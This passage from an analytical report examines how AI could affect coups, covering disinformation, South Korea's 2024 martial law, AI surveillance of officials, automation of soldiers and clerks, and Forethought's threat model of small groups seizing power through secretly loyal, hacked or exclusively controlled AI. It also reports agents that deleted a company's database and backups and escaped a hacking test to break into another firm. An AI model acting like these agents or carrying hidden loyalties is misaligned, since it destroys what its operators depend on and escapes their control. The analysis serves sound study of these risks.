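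Moderation is worse in languages with fewer trained moderators, and detection software works less well in languages with fewer recordings to train on. Malian officials have little reason to expect a faster response to a video in Bambara than the French government got from Meta over the video of a fake coup in France.

Low trust in official channels is probably the most serious of these weaknesses, because people may not believe even a genuine denial. In Gabon, for example, many people did not believe that the video of their president was real.

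Low internet access limits the reach of AI. Only about 13% of people in Chad and fewer than 20% in Mozambique used the internet in 2025, so a TikTok campaign can reach few people directly in either country. This protects better against an uprising than against a coup, because a coup depends on a small number of officers, who are more likely than most people to own a smartphone. Poor access also makes corrections harder to spread, since someone who hears a false story at the market can't look it up.

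False reports of a coup did not lead to one in Côte d'Ivoire or France, so fragile states and established democracies may differ less in practice than these weaknesses suggest.

*AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) argues that the risk from surveillance may be greatest in semi-democratic countries. China built its system over decades, on top of a dense network of neighbourhood committees and local police. A semi-democratic government can now buy important parts of such a system ready-made, and Carrozza and colleagues name Sri Lanka, the Philippines and Indonesia among the interested countries. They give no example of a leader who has used a purchased system to stay in power illegally, so this is a forecast. It fits the students' finding that hybrid regimes have the most coups, since those governments have the most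 to fear.

### South Korea's six hours of martial law

An officer can check a rumour about a coup by phoning a colleague, but voters in a national election have to trust the people who counted the votes. False claims about elections can therefore last for years, and they helped one president justify sending soldiers against his own country's institutions.

In 2024 South Korea's conservative president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced a National Assembly with a liberal majority. At 10:28 p.m. on 3 December he declared martial law on television, saying there were "anti-state forces" in the opposition. About 1,900 police officers blocked the Assembly, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect, and some lawmakers climbed the walls to get in. More than 200 soldiers arrived around midnight. *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence* (Regan, Seo and Bae, 2026) describes how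 citizens and parliamentary staff barricaded the entrances. The Korea Daily's *South Korean parliament overturns President Yoon's martial law declaration* reports that all 190 lawmakers present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it within six hours of his broadcast.

The Constitutional Court unanimously removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In the verdict, translated as *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the court found that he had told commanders to break down the doors and drag out the people inside. It also found that his defence minister had told a military intelligence unit to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders.

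In February 2026 a district court convicted Yoon of leading an insurrection and sentenced him to life in prison. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that the judges convicted him because he had sent troops to stop the Assembly from working. They did not treat an unlawful declaration of martial law as an insurrection in itself. On the court's findings, Yoon attempted a self-coup.

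Yoon says he meant only to warn the opposition about its abuse of legislative power. The Constitutional Court rejected this defence, but it also criticised the opposition, which had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials since Yoon took office. Hong notes in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading* that the judges thought the opposition should have sought dialogue and compromise. Yoon has appealed against the life sentence. The special counsel is again seeking the death penalty, and the appeals court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

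### What the video channels did

Right-wing YouTubers in South Korea had long claimed that the liberals won their majority by fraud. On the night of martial law, hundreds of soldiers also went to offices of the National Election Commission. Prosecutors alleged that a squad had orders to arrest 30 commission officials, and that other soldiers were to copy data from the commission's servers or take the servers away. The commission says courts have found every past allegation of fraud groundless, as Associated Press' *YouTube election fraud conspiracy theories fuel impeached South Korean president* (2025) reports.

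Lee Hai-min, a lawmaker from a small opposition party who used to work in Google's IT department, blamed YouTube's recommendation system for Yoon's behaviour. She had studied his public address and concluded that he believed the rumours, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. But the address can't show what YouTube recommended to him, and the Associated Press said it was unclear whether he believed the rumours or was using them.

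Yoon also had more direct links with the YouTubers, so he didn't need an algorithm to find their videos. He invited some of them to his inauguration, and one boasted that the president listened to his show even while sleeping. Ko, whose channel has 1.1 million subscribers, told Reuters he hoped Yoon would listen to YouTubers to learn what the public thought.

The timing also makes it unlikely that the videos were the main cause. Prosecutors say Yoon first raised the idea of emergency powers in late March or early April 2024, shortly before the general election that enlarged the liberal majority. Claims of fraud in that election therefore can't have given him the idea, although similar claims about earlier elections were already circulating.

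YouTube's recommendations may have mattered more to Yoon's supporters, whose placards repeated the channels' claims. It is hard to say how much because, according to *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026), an audit of the platform during a French campaign, most studies of whether its recommendations favour one political side have used American data. Politicians and lawyers certainly gave the claims more authority. One of Yoon's lawyers told the Constitutional Court that the election commission's password, "12345", seemed designed to let China in, a theory that The Korea Times (2025) traced to far-right YouTubers and media outlets.

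Nothing in the Constitutional Court's spoken verdict suggests that AI-made content played any part in Yoon's declaration of martial law. The most dangerous pretext involved real drones flown into North Korea. According to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026), an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years on 4 December 2026 over the flights, which were meant to provoke a reaction that would justify martial law.

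### The courthouse riot and the trials

Early on 19 January 2025, after a judge approved Yoon's continued detention, dozens of his supporters stormed the Seoul Western District Court. Prosecutors indicted 63 people (Human Rights Watch, 2025). In one group of 49 defendants, 40 received prison sentences. The longest was five years, for a 19-year-old accused of trying to set fire to the building (Asia Economy, *40 Out of 49 Participants in Seobu District Court Riot Sentenced*). An appeals court upheld most of the prison terms in December 2025 (Financial News, *Most of 36 Defendants in Seoul Western District Court Incident*, 2025).

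The rioters watched videos, but they also had leaders offline. Human Rights Watch says the pastor Jun Kwang-hoon helped fuel the pro-Yoon protests, and in March 2025 he was under investigation for inciting insurrection. Financial News reported that an evangelist from his church went on trial for inciting the rioters and received a sentence of three and a half years.

Prosecutors have indicted 75 people over martial law itself, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted*. Trial courts sentenced the former defence minister to 30 years, the national police chief to 12 and five senior military commanders to between nine and 18. On 19 November 2026 the Supreme Court called the declaration "inherently unconstitutional and unlawful", but said each defendant's guilt of insurrection depends on their own intent. In July it had upheld a separate seven-year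 sentence for Yoon (Kapoor, 2026, *South Korea top court upholds Yoon's 7-year sentence*).

These rulings have not convinced everyone. After Yoon received a life sentence, his party's leader endorsed his reasons for declaring martial law and accused the new government of controlling the courts. The share of South Koreans who considered the declaration an insurrection fell from 71% just afterward to 57% by November 2026, according to Gallup Korea. Online persuasion may have contributed to the fall, but so may party loyalty and the passage of time, and polls can't separate their effects.

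### Washington and Brasília

Claims of election fraud are similar across countries. Asia Economy's *'Election Fraud' Controversies in the US and Japan* found Japanese YouTube videos claiming, as people also do in South Korea, that early voting is insecure and that the makers of counting machines can't be trusted.

On 6 January 2021 a crowd broke into the US Capitol while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory over President Donald Trump. AI-made content had no significant role because few people could make it yet. Recommendation systems probably helped some protesters find one another. A Facebook group named "Stop the Steal" gained more than 300,000 members in about a day in November 2020, before the company removed it.

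But the claim that the election was stolen came from President Trump himself, and television carried it to millions. A Delaware judge later found that statements Fox News broadcast about the voting-machine company Dominion were false, and Fox paid $787.5 million to settle the case. At a rally just before the attack, Trump told supporters to "fight like hell" and also to protest peacefully.

Juries convicted leaders of two far-right groups, the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys, of seditious conspiracy. Trump pardoned most of the rioters in January 2025. No criminal trial of Trump over these events reached a verdict. Colorado's supreme court found that he had engaged in insurrection, but the US Supreme Court overturned its decision without settling that question. Whether he attempted a self-coup therefore remains in dispute.

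Brazil's courts reached a verdict on former president Jair Bolsonaro. On 8 January 2023, a week after Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva took office, supporters of the defeated Bolsonaro ransacked Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace in Brasília. Calls to travel to the capital spread partly through WhatsApp and Telegram groups, where people forward messages to one another and no recommendation system ranks them.

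Bolsonaro had attacked the country's voting machines for years. The electoral court barred him from office until 2030, partly because he had attacked the machines before foreign ambassadors on state television. In September 2025 a Supreme Court panel convicted him of attempting a coup, by four votes to one, and sentenced him to 27 years and three months. He denied the charges. The panel found that the plotting began while he was still president, so in this report's terms it was an attempted self-coup.

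### Romania's annulled election

TikTok's recommendation system was probably the form of AI that mattered most in Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who ran as an independent, campaigned mainly on TikTok. He won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote, although most polls had put him far behind. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December, two days before the run-off, citing undeclared funding and the unlawful, hidden use of digital technologies and AI in the campaign.

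Intelligence files that the president declassified described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became highly active in the two weeks before the vote. They also described payments of about $381,000 from one donor to TikTok users, although Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. Much of this activity relied on people and money rather than AI. The Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, then in government, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The party said it had not intended to help him.

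Nobody has shown how many votes any of this changed. Many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have wanted an outsider anyway. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, warned in January 2025 that courts should not annul elections on the basis of classified intelligence alone. The warning matters because a leader attempting a self-coup could also claim that online manipulation had spoiled an election and cancel the result.

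The authorities barred Georgescu from the new election, which Nicușor Dan won in May 2025. That September, prosecutors sent Georgescu to trial with the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and others. They allege that the two men planned to make protests against the annulment violent, and that police stopped Potra's armed group on its way to Bucharest. Georgescu denied the accusations.

### Who refused

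The vote in Seoul needed 151 of the Assembly's 300 members, so it would have failed if the police had kept out 40 of the lawmakers who got in. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *2024 Martial Law Crisis in South Korea and Democratic Resilience*, field commanders deliberately delayed the operation while people stood in front of armoured vehicles. Other soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, I-CONnect reports. The Constitutional Court credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of the troops and police. Most of the senior commanders had obeyed, so the reluctance came from the lower ranks.

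The Assembly's 2024 vote would not have been enough on its own. The troops withdrew after it, but in 1952 a South Korean president had ignored a similar resolution.

In the United States, Vice President Mike Pence refused to reject the electoral votes that made Biden president. Republican officials in Georgia refused to change their state's result, and senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign if Trump put an ally in charge of the department. Congress finished the count that night. In Brazil, the former heads of the army and the air force testified that they had refused to support Bolsonaro's plan. The Supreme Court panel found that the head of the navy had supported it, and convicted him too. Police cleared the buildings in Brasília within hours.

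Romania's defence, by contrast, depended on obedience to a court. Officials carried out the judges' orders, and the country had to rely on the judges to use that power honestly.

Established democracies seem safer from military coups, because an officer who starts one can expect hardly anyone to follow. They are less clearly safer from self-coups. Many people in South Korea, the United States and Brazil believed false claims about elections, and good internet access helped those claims spread. But the leaders of these countries needed the cooperation of many officials, judges and soldiers, who could refuse. Fragile states have such people too, as the presidential guard in Benin showed, but fewer independent institutions to support them.

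Hardly any of these refusals depended on detecting fake content. Pence and the Brazilian generals knew what their presidents wanted and refused, and more convincing propaganda would probably not have changed their minds. A technology that let leaders act without the cooperation of such officials would be more dangerous. In Seoul, the commander looking for the 14 people had to ask the deputy head of the intelligence service to find them, but he wouldn't have needed to ask if he'd had his own tracking system.

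## Can AI replace the soldiers and officials whose loyalty a ruler needs?

President Yoon needed soldiers and police to clear the National Assembly, and they helped to defeat his plan by working slowly. Every ruler depends on other people in this way. A minimum coalition is the smallest set of people whose cooperation someone needs to take or hold power. It includes generals and police chiefs, but also the technicians who keep the state broadcaster on the air and the clerks who pay the troops. AI could make the coalition smaller by doing some of its members' work.

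Members of the coalition can fail a ruler by shirking, as in Seoul, or by leaking a plan to the people it threatens. They can also refuse an order openly, or defect and use their weapons for the other side. One refusal at the wrong moment can end a coup, while a government can survive years of shirking in the tax office.

In August 1991, coup plotters in Moscow needed Alpha, an elite KGB assault unit, to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was. Its officers expected a massacre of the crowd outside and refused to attack. Thousands of other soldiers were in the city, but few had the training for the job. After the coup failed, the officers had good reason to exaggerate their resistance, but the attack never happened.

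In February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines sent helicopter gunships to attack a military camp in Manila held by rebel officers and protected by a huge crowd. The crews landed inside the camp and joined the rebels, and Marcos fled the country the next day. Armed drones would have had no crews on board to defect, but the people controlling them might still have changed sides.

### What loyal subordinates cost

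From the end of the Second World War to the late 1980s, autocrats lost power in coups more often than in any other way, the political scientist Steven Feldstein said in an interview with the Human Rights Foundation. Rulers have therefore developed many kinds of coup-proofing, such as splitting the army into rival units, moving commanders before they can build a following, and giving relatives the key posts. Some hire foreigners with no local political allies. By 2011 Abu Dhabi had hired a company run by the American Erik Prince to raise a battalion of foreign soldiers, partly to put down any revolt.

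Most of these measures make it harder for officers to coordinate a coup, which also makes it harder for their units to fight together. A general who wins wars is a dangerous rival, so rulers often promote someone loyal but mediocre. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off. A favoured guard can also become a threat, as happened to Ali Bongo in Gabon. In Niger, the presidential guard under General Tiani removed the elected president in 2023.

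Xi Jinping may be weakening China's armed forces by removing senior commanders. In January 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the armed forces with much operational experience. War on the Rocks' *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) reports that five of the six people Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are now gone. The remaining members are Xi and a career discipline inspector who has never commanded troops in the field. By one estimate, barely a fifth of the military's key posts have permanent occupants. The reason for the removals is uncertain, though some analysts think the two men had argued with Xi about how fast the army could modernise.

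### Watching officials more closely

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, October 2026; listed in Schneier's *Essays*, 2026) that AI might let a ruler have subordinates who are both able and obedient. They say a ruler can use AI either to watch officials so closely that they dare not shirk or plot, or to replace them.

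The paper's example of monitoring officials is Zero Trust, a system that the Chinese Academy of Sciences built with the Communist Party's discipline bodies to find corruption. It compared records from more than 150 databases, mapped each official's family and friends, and looked for signs such as a jump in savings, a new car or a relative's bid for a government contract. When the estimated chance of corruption passed a set level, it alerted the authorities. Zero Trust flagged about 8,700 officials before local governments began to abandon it. The paper's explanation is that it probably worked too well for the officials it monitored.

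*Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019), the original newspaper report, supports the number but makes the system look less powerful. The system had caught 8,721 people since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. It covered only 30 fairly poor counties and cities far from the centres of power, about 1% of the country's administrative area. One researcher said they had chosen these places to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful bureaucrats. A discipline official in Hunan province told Chen that his agency used the results only as a reference and that people always made the final decision.

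At least three local governments in Hunan had switched the system off by then, and none explained why. Researchers on the project said it made officials uncomfortable, but they had reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that their system wasn't very useful. One of them admitted that it was bad at explaining how it reached its conclusions. There was also a legal objection, since no law gave a machine the right to search sensitive databases.

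China still uses AI to look for corrupt officials. *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025 after AI flagged several public tenders. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders.

Corruption is easier to detect than disloyalty because bribes leave traces. A plotter who holds meetings may leave traces too. But the provincial officer in the earlier example had no plan before the general appeared on television. Software can't detect an intention that hasn't formed yet, and coups succeed largely because of officers like this one.

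Closer surveillance can also fail to deter an officer from joining a coup. In the earlier example, the officer lost 8 by joining a failed coup and nothing by staying loyal through one, and joined if the coup's chance of success was above two thirds. Suppose AI makes punishment more certain, so that the loss from joining a failed coup rises to 12. The officer still joins, but only if the chance of success is above three quarters.

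But suppose the system also accuses loyal officers, so that staying loyal through a failed coup has an average payoff of −4. Joining is then worth 2*p* − 12(1 − *p*), and staying loyal is worth −2*p* − 4(1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is two thirds, the same threshold as without the system. These payoffs are invented, but they show that a monitoring system has to be accurate as well as frightening.

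Democracies also depend on imperfect monitoring. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't fully observe what they think or do. AI is making officials easier to monitor by merging records that used to be kept in separate systems, so a leader could find and punish large numbers of officials who seem disloyal. This might be most useful to a leader planning a self-coup, who could remove officials likely to refuse illegal orders before giving any.

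### Doing without them

Gunitsky and Schneier's first example of AI replacing people comes from Russian television. In March 2022, weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the editor Marina Ovsyannikova ran onto the set of Channel One's evening news with a sign telling viewers not to believe propaganda. In October 2024, Margarita Simonyan, who runs the RT network, told an interviewer that a growing number of its presenters were not real people and that AI had generated their faces and voices.

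The two events are less closely related than they seem. Ovsyannikova worked for a domestic channel, while RT broadcasts mainly to foreigners. Simonyan said that artificial presenters need no salary and that the police won't arrest them or search their homes. She may have been thinking as much about costs and police in countries hostile to RT as about disloyal staff. She also gave no figure that anyone could check. Ovsyannikova was an editor, so replacing the presenters would not have removed her, and an editor could still change the words an artificial presenter reads.

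The United Arab Emirates has a much larger plan. Its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced in 2026 that within two years the government would move half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The official text, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, refers to "autonomous execution and decision-making". It also says the government will assess ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology, which gives them a reason to count as much as possible towards the target.

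The agents introduced so far have modest tasks. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes the first four: one checks data for tax auditors, one supports government procurement staff, one looks up information for customer service workers, and one helps run IT systems. The government also plans to train 80,000 employees to use such agents. Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services* quotes the minister in charge as saying that the technology "does not replace people", though the Presidential Court plans to move 75% of its services to agentic AI.

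Mohamed Roushdy, a technology executive at a finance company, told Computer Weekly that the 50% target was achievable if it included work that people do with AI's help, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas were still some way off (*UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*). *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 technology partners had joined the project by late November 2026. The plan may well change how the government works, but there is no sign yet that it has made the rulers less dependent on their officials.

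Russia's digital development minister has said AI could replace half of his country's officials, and democratic governments are automating too. In April 2026 the US government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses of AI in federal agencies, 70% more than in the last year of the Biden administration, according to an article by Schneier and Nathan Sanders. Their earlier essay *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025) points out that new leaders struggle to impose their will on a large civil service, but can easily change the instructions of an AI model that does the same work.

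Suppose a president wants to deny benefits to people in districts that voted for the opposition. If 2,000 officials handle the applications, the president has to tell all of them or invent a rule that has the same effect, and at least one official will probably talk to a journalist. If a single model handles the applications, a few people can change its instructions in an afternoon. Applicants might eventually notice the pattern, but no local official would have received an illegal order to refuse or leak.

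### The last mile

Rulers need people to make decisions and people to carry them out. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that AI helps much more with the first than the second. AI can help an autocrat spot opponents, but stopping them still depends on coercion by people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Zero Trust had this problem on a small scale, because it could flag an official but needed another official to act.

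How much of a problem this is depends on the work. AI is already good at paperwork, which is mostly text and numbers. Officials still sign the decisions, but a government could drop this requirement, and the Emirati announcement suggests that some want to.

Monitoring is also partly automated. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that Russia's Investigative Committee uses AI to search terabytes of video, and that its head says the software has identified hundreds of suspects. A police force that once needed a hundred people to watch the footage might now need five, but people still have to check the results and make the arrests.

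Policing needs far more people, because officers have to search houses, make arrests and guard prisoners, and a crowd may try to stop them. To drag lawmakers out of South Korea's National Assembly, a robot would have had to climb over a barricade and restrain struggling people without killing anyone. No government is known to use such robots to make arrests.

The evidence on replacing soldiers is more mixed. Both sides in Ukraine use many small armed drones, and software can steer some of them through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a position and taken prisoners using only drones and ground robots. But people controlled those machines, and others had to transport, arm and repair them. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum essay, predicts that engineers will become the basis of military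 power, but it also describes drone warfare at the front as physically demanding work that requires initiative.

Larger drones have needed even more people. In the 2010s the US Air Force used well over a hundred people, including pilots, mechanics and analysts, to keep one patrol of armed Predators or Reapers in the air around the clock. Since then, better software has probably reduced the work for pilots and analysts more than for mechanics.

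The fewer people each machine needs, the more carefully a ruler can choose them. Suppose a ruler wants 2,000 armed drones over the capital and each needs three people. He then needs 6,000 people, about as many as a large brigade, and some of them will have relatives among the protesters. If one operator can supervise 20 drones and one technician can maintain ten, he needs only 100 operators and 200 technicians. He could choose all 300 from his home region, pay them very well and watch every one of them.

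Drones can shoot at a crowd, though they can't hold a ministry or arrest a judge. In January 2026 Iran's government needed large numbers of men willing to fire on protesters. With drones it might have needed far fewer, and they could have worked from a room where they couldn't hear the protesters. Automation therefore seems likely to make refusing to shoot less effective before it does the same to other kinds of refusal. The helicopter crews in Manila and the army unit in Madagascar decided the outcome by refusing to use force against crowds or the rebels those crowds were protecting.

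Armies may also resist handing over command to AI. A War on the Rocks essay counted articles in the Chinese military's official newspaper that explicitly gave a human commander the final say over AI, and found 45 in 2018 and 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same period, so the share giving humans the final say grew from about 4.7% to 6.1%. The newspaper prints what the leadership allows, which may not be what officers think or what the army would do in a war. The essay argues that Xi hopes machines will make up for commanders he doesn't trust. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly that the purges and the investment in AI are happening at the same time.

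### The engineers who run the machines

Gunitsky and Schneier think that rulers who automate will come to depend on a new group, the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the systems and whose work the ruler can't judge. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guard that protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer could block a warning to the ruler or delay it by a few hours. That might be enough for a coup to succeed, since a coup attempt can be over within a day.

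Their evidence that governments already fear losing such people comes from Russia. When IT specialists began to leave in 2022, the government excused them from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. These concessions show that the specialists were valuable and hard to replace, but not that they had any power over the president. No engineers are known to have used a surveillance system to help a coup.

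Engineers are few, but each may be able to do much more damage than a soldier. An order still goes ahead if one soldier in 10,000 refuses to shoot, but a ruler has to worry about every engineer if any one of them can secretly disable the system. If each engineer has a 2% chance of being willing to do it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is willing rises with the number of engineers.

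| Engineers with access | Chance of sabotage if one person can do it | Chance if it takes two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 87% | 60% |
| 20 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.4% |

A ruler can therefore gain a lot by requiring two people to approve every change, and even more by reducing the number of engineers. The figures in the last column are too high, because two disloyal engineers would first have to find each other and, like officers who dislike a president, they can't safely ask whether a colleague would join them. But the 2% is an assumption, and it could rise quickly if the engineers thought the ruler was about to fall.

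Many governments can't build advanced AI themselves, so some of these engineers will be foreigners. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the Emirati project's partners. Foreign engineers, like foreign soldiers, are attractive to a ruler because they have no family in a rival faction. But the engineers' own government may interfere. In June 2026 the United States barred foreign nationals from using Fable, a model made by the American company Anthropic. Schneier notes that the company couldn't tell Americans from foreigners, so it shut off access for everyone. The order lasted less than a month, but a ruler whose police depended on such a model could have lost access during an uprising.

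### When AI does the engineering

The weakest part of the argument about engineers is probably its assumption that AI systems will keep needing many people to run them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find flaws in important software that thousands of developers had missed, and work out how to exploit them without expert guidance. A model that can do this could also maintain a ruler's surveillance system and check every change an engineer makes for sabotage.

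The ruler would still have to trust whoever supplies the checking model, since someone could build a secret loyalty into it. The same abilities would also help outsiders break into the system. An AI system can also disobey without being loyal to anyone else. Schneier and a co-author list several cases from 2026 in which agents did their task in a way their controllers didn't intend. One deleted a company's database and all its backups while trying to fix a problem, and an OpenAI model escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company's systems. Replacing disloyal officials with such agents might reduce the number of plots but cause more accidents, including when the ruler most needs the agents to work.

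People would also have to guard the data centres, repair the power supply and replace broken chips. These workers would be easier to watch than programmers, because most of their work is visible. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* guesses that the most effective states will depend on at most a few hundred powerful people in technology and between 1,000 and 100,000 skilled engineers. It gives no data for this, and the estimate for engineers could be much too high if AI takes over most of their work.

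AI therefore seems able to shrink the minimum coalition a great deal, but probably not to one person. A smaller coalition isn't always safer for a ruler, because each remaining member can demand more. A ruler who depends on five engineers may have to give them all whatever they want, whereas he could dismiss any one of ten thousand guards. A system that could do the work of any one of the engineers would help him most, because none of them would then be essential.

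### A state that doesn't need its people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary people, not only soldiers and officials, could lose their influence over the state even if nobody plots to take it from them. People influence governments and economies partly through deliberate choices, such as voting, and partly because economies, armies and offices can't run without their work. Kulveit and colleagues think the second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

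Wages have made up about 60% of American economic output for over a century, so the government's income depends heavily on people having jobs. If AI did most of the work, the government could fund itself by taxing AI companies' profits. It would then lose little money if its citizens were unhealthy, badly educated or on strike, so it would have less reason to give them a say in how they are governed. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* adds that AI workers could make strikes against a new ruler ineffective.

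Competition could push governments to replace people with AI without anyone wanting the result. A ministry that involves people in every decision may be slower than one that doesn't, and a company that insists on human workers may lose customers. Kulveit and colleagues also expect the companies that benefit to spend some of their profits influencing laws and public opinion, which would make the process harder to reverse. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

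This argument is theoretical, and history supports only part of it. Governments have often ignored the wishes of people whose work they needed. Medieval lords, for example, depended completely on their peasants but gave them no vote. Democracies also pay attention to pensioners, who mostly don't work but do vote, so needing people's labour isn't the only reason a government listens to them.

However, people can resist by refusing to work when the law no longer protects them. The military government in Ghana that Davidson describes might not have had to give up power if machines could have kept the ports, hospitals and offices open.

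Oil states are the closest comparison, because they too can live on income that requires few workers. Many are autocracies, but Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and its voters kept control of the money. This suggests that who controls the government when the new income arrives matters. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as soldiers, police officers and clerks, so it could not have ignored an election result as easily as a government with machines to do that work.

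## Could a few people with advanced AI seize a state?

A state that no longer needed its soldiers and clerks would also be easier for outsiders to take over. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (Forethought, April 2025), makes the fullest case for this. It argues that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a country, including an established democracy.

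They use the word "coup" broadly, to include self-coups and seizures of power by the head of an AI company. Powell and Thyne would not count the second kind, because a company executive isn't part of the state's elite.

### The argument

Forethought's first premise is that AI will surpass the best human experts in the skills that matter for taking power, such as strategy, weapons development, persuasion and hacking, and that it will control robots that can do physical work. Forethought did not claim that such AI existed in 2025, but said many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

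The second premise is that people can copy an AI system but not a human expert. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies, working around the clock and thinking much faster than people. Whoever controlled them could put more skilled labour into planning, hacking and weapons research than the rest of the world combined.

The third premise is that very few people might control this labour. A ruler has to win over human subordinates, who can refuse, but an AI system's loyalties depend on its training and on who may give it orders. Forethought describes three risk factors that could leave one person in control.

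One risk is singular loyalty, in which an AI system openly obeys one leader whatever the law requires. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a foreign rival buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which comes first. Even honest engineers would find this hard to decide, because the president, the legislature and the courts may all disagree about what is legal in a constitutional crisis, and a robot that refuses orders too readily is no use in a war.

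An AI system has a secret loyalty if it has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. Forethought thinks a senior executive at a leading AI company is most likely to create such a system. If AI systems did most of the company's research, a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helped to build, and the army might eventually buy one of them.

The third risk factor is exclusive access to AI capabilities. One company might pull far ahead of the others, or a government might merge all advanced AI work into a single project. A company could also restrict its most dangerous models and replace its researchers with AI until only a few senior people could use the best systems freely.

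These risk factors reinforce one another. For example, an executive with exclusive access to the best research models could use them to insert a secret loyalty that auditors with weaker tools would miss.

### Routes to power

Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, and also considers how AI could help with an ordinary coup or self-coup.

| Route | Who might use it | What has to exist first |
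| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering military AI to act illegally | Head of state or senior officer | Autonomous weapons in wide use that put one leader's orders first |
| Activating a secret loyalty in military AI | Leader of an AI company | Autonomous weapons in wide use and a loyalty that testers missed |
| Hacking military AI | Anyone with a large lead in hacking | Autonomous weapons in wide use with shared weaknesses |
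| Secretly building a new force | Company leader, head of state or senior officer | AI that can design and manufacture weapons with hardly any human help |
| Getting AI help with an ordinary coup or self-coup | Officers or head of state | Much better AI advice, propaganda or hacking than opponents have |

The people in the middle column have different advantages. A head of state can demand obedient systems in the name of national security, and military officials can influence what the army buys. Company leaders control how their models are trained and see them months before the public does. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds foreign enemies to the list, because an enemy who hacks an automated army can take control of it as well as disable it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that thieves could also steal a powerful model from its developer.

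The last route seems to require the least new technology. In Forethought's example, most officers rely on the same AI adviser. Plotters hack it so that it tells all of them at once that the coup has the army's support and can't be stopped. Each officer knows the others use the adviser too, so its message could work like the general's broadcast described earlier. But the officers could still phone one another, and the trick would work only on an army that had learned to trust the adviser.

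### How capable is AI at the end of 2026?

AI has already surpassed the best humans in some kinds of intellectual work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI ran about 10,000 coordinated AI agents for 88 hours to resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. This fits Forethought's first two premises well, since the agents together achieved what no mathematician had.

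AI's success at mathematical proofs is weaker evidence about its ability to help people seize power. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a proof and discard the ones that fail, because a computer can check them. Nobody can check a plan for taking over a capital this way, or practise it thousands of times.

Hacking has the best public evidence of any skill on Forethought's list. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests to judge Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found flaws thousands of developers had missed. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend at turning known flaws into working attacks, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

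Mythos's advantage at finding flaws is less certain. In May 2026, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits to organisations using Mythos for defence, so people were also searching much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, an unusually well-checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms.

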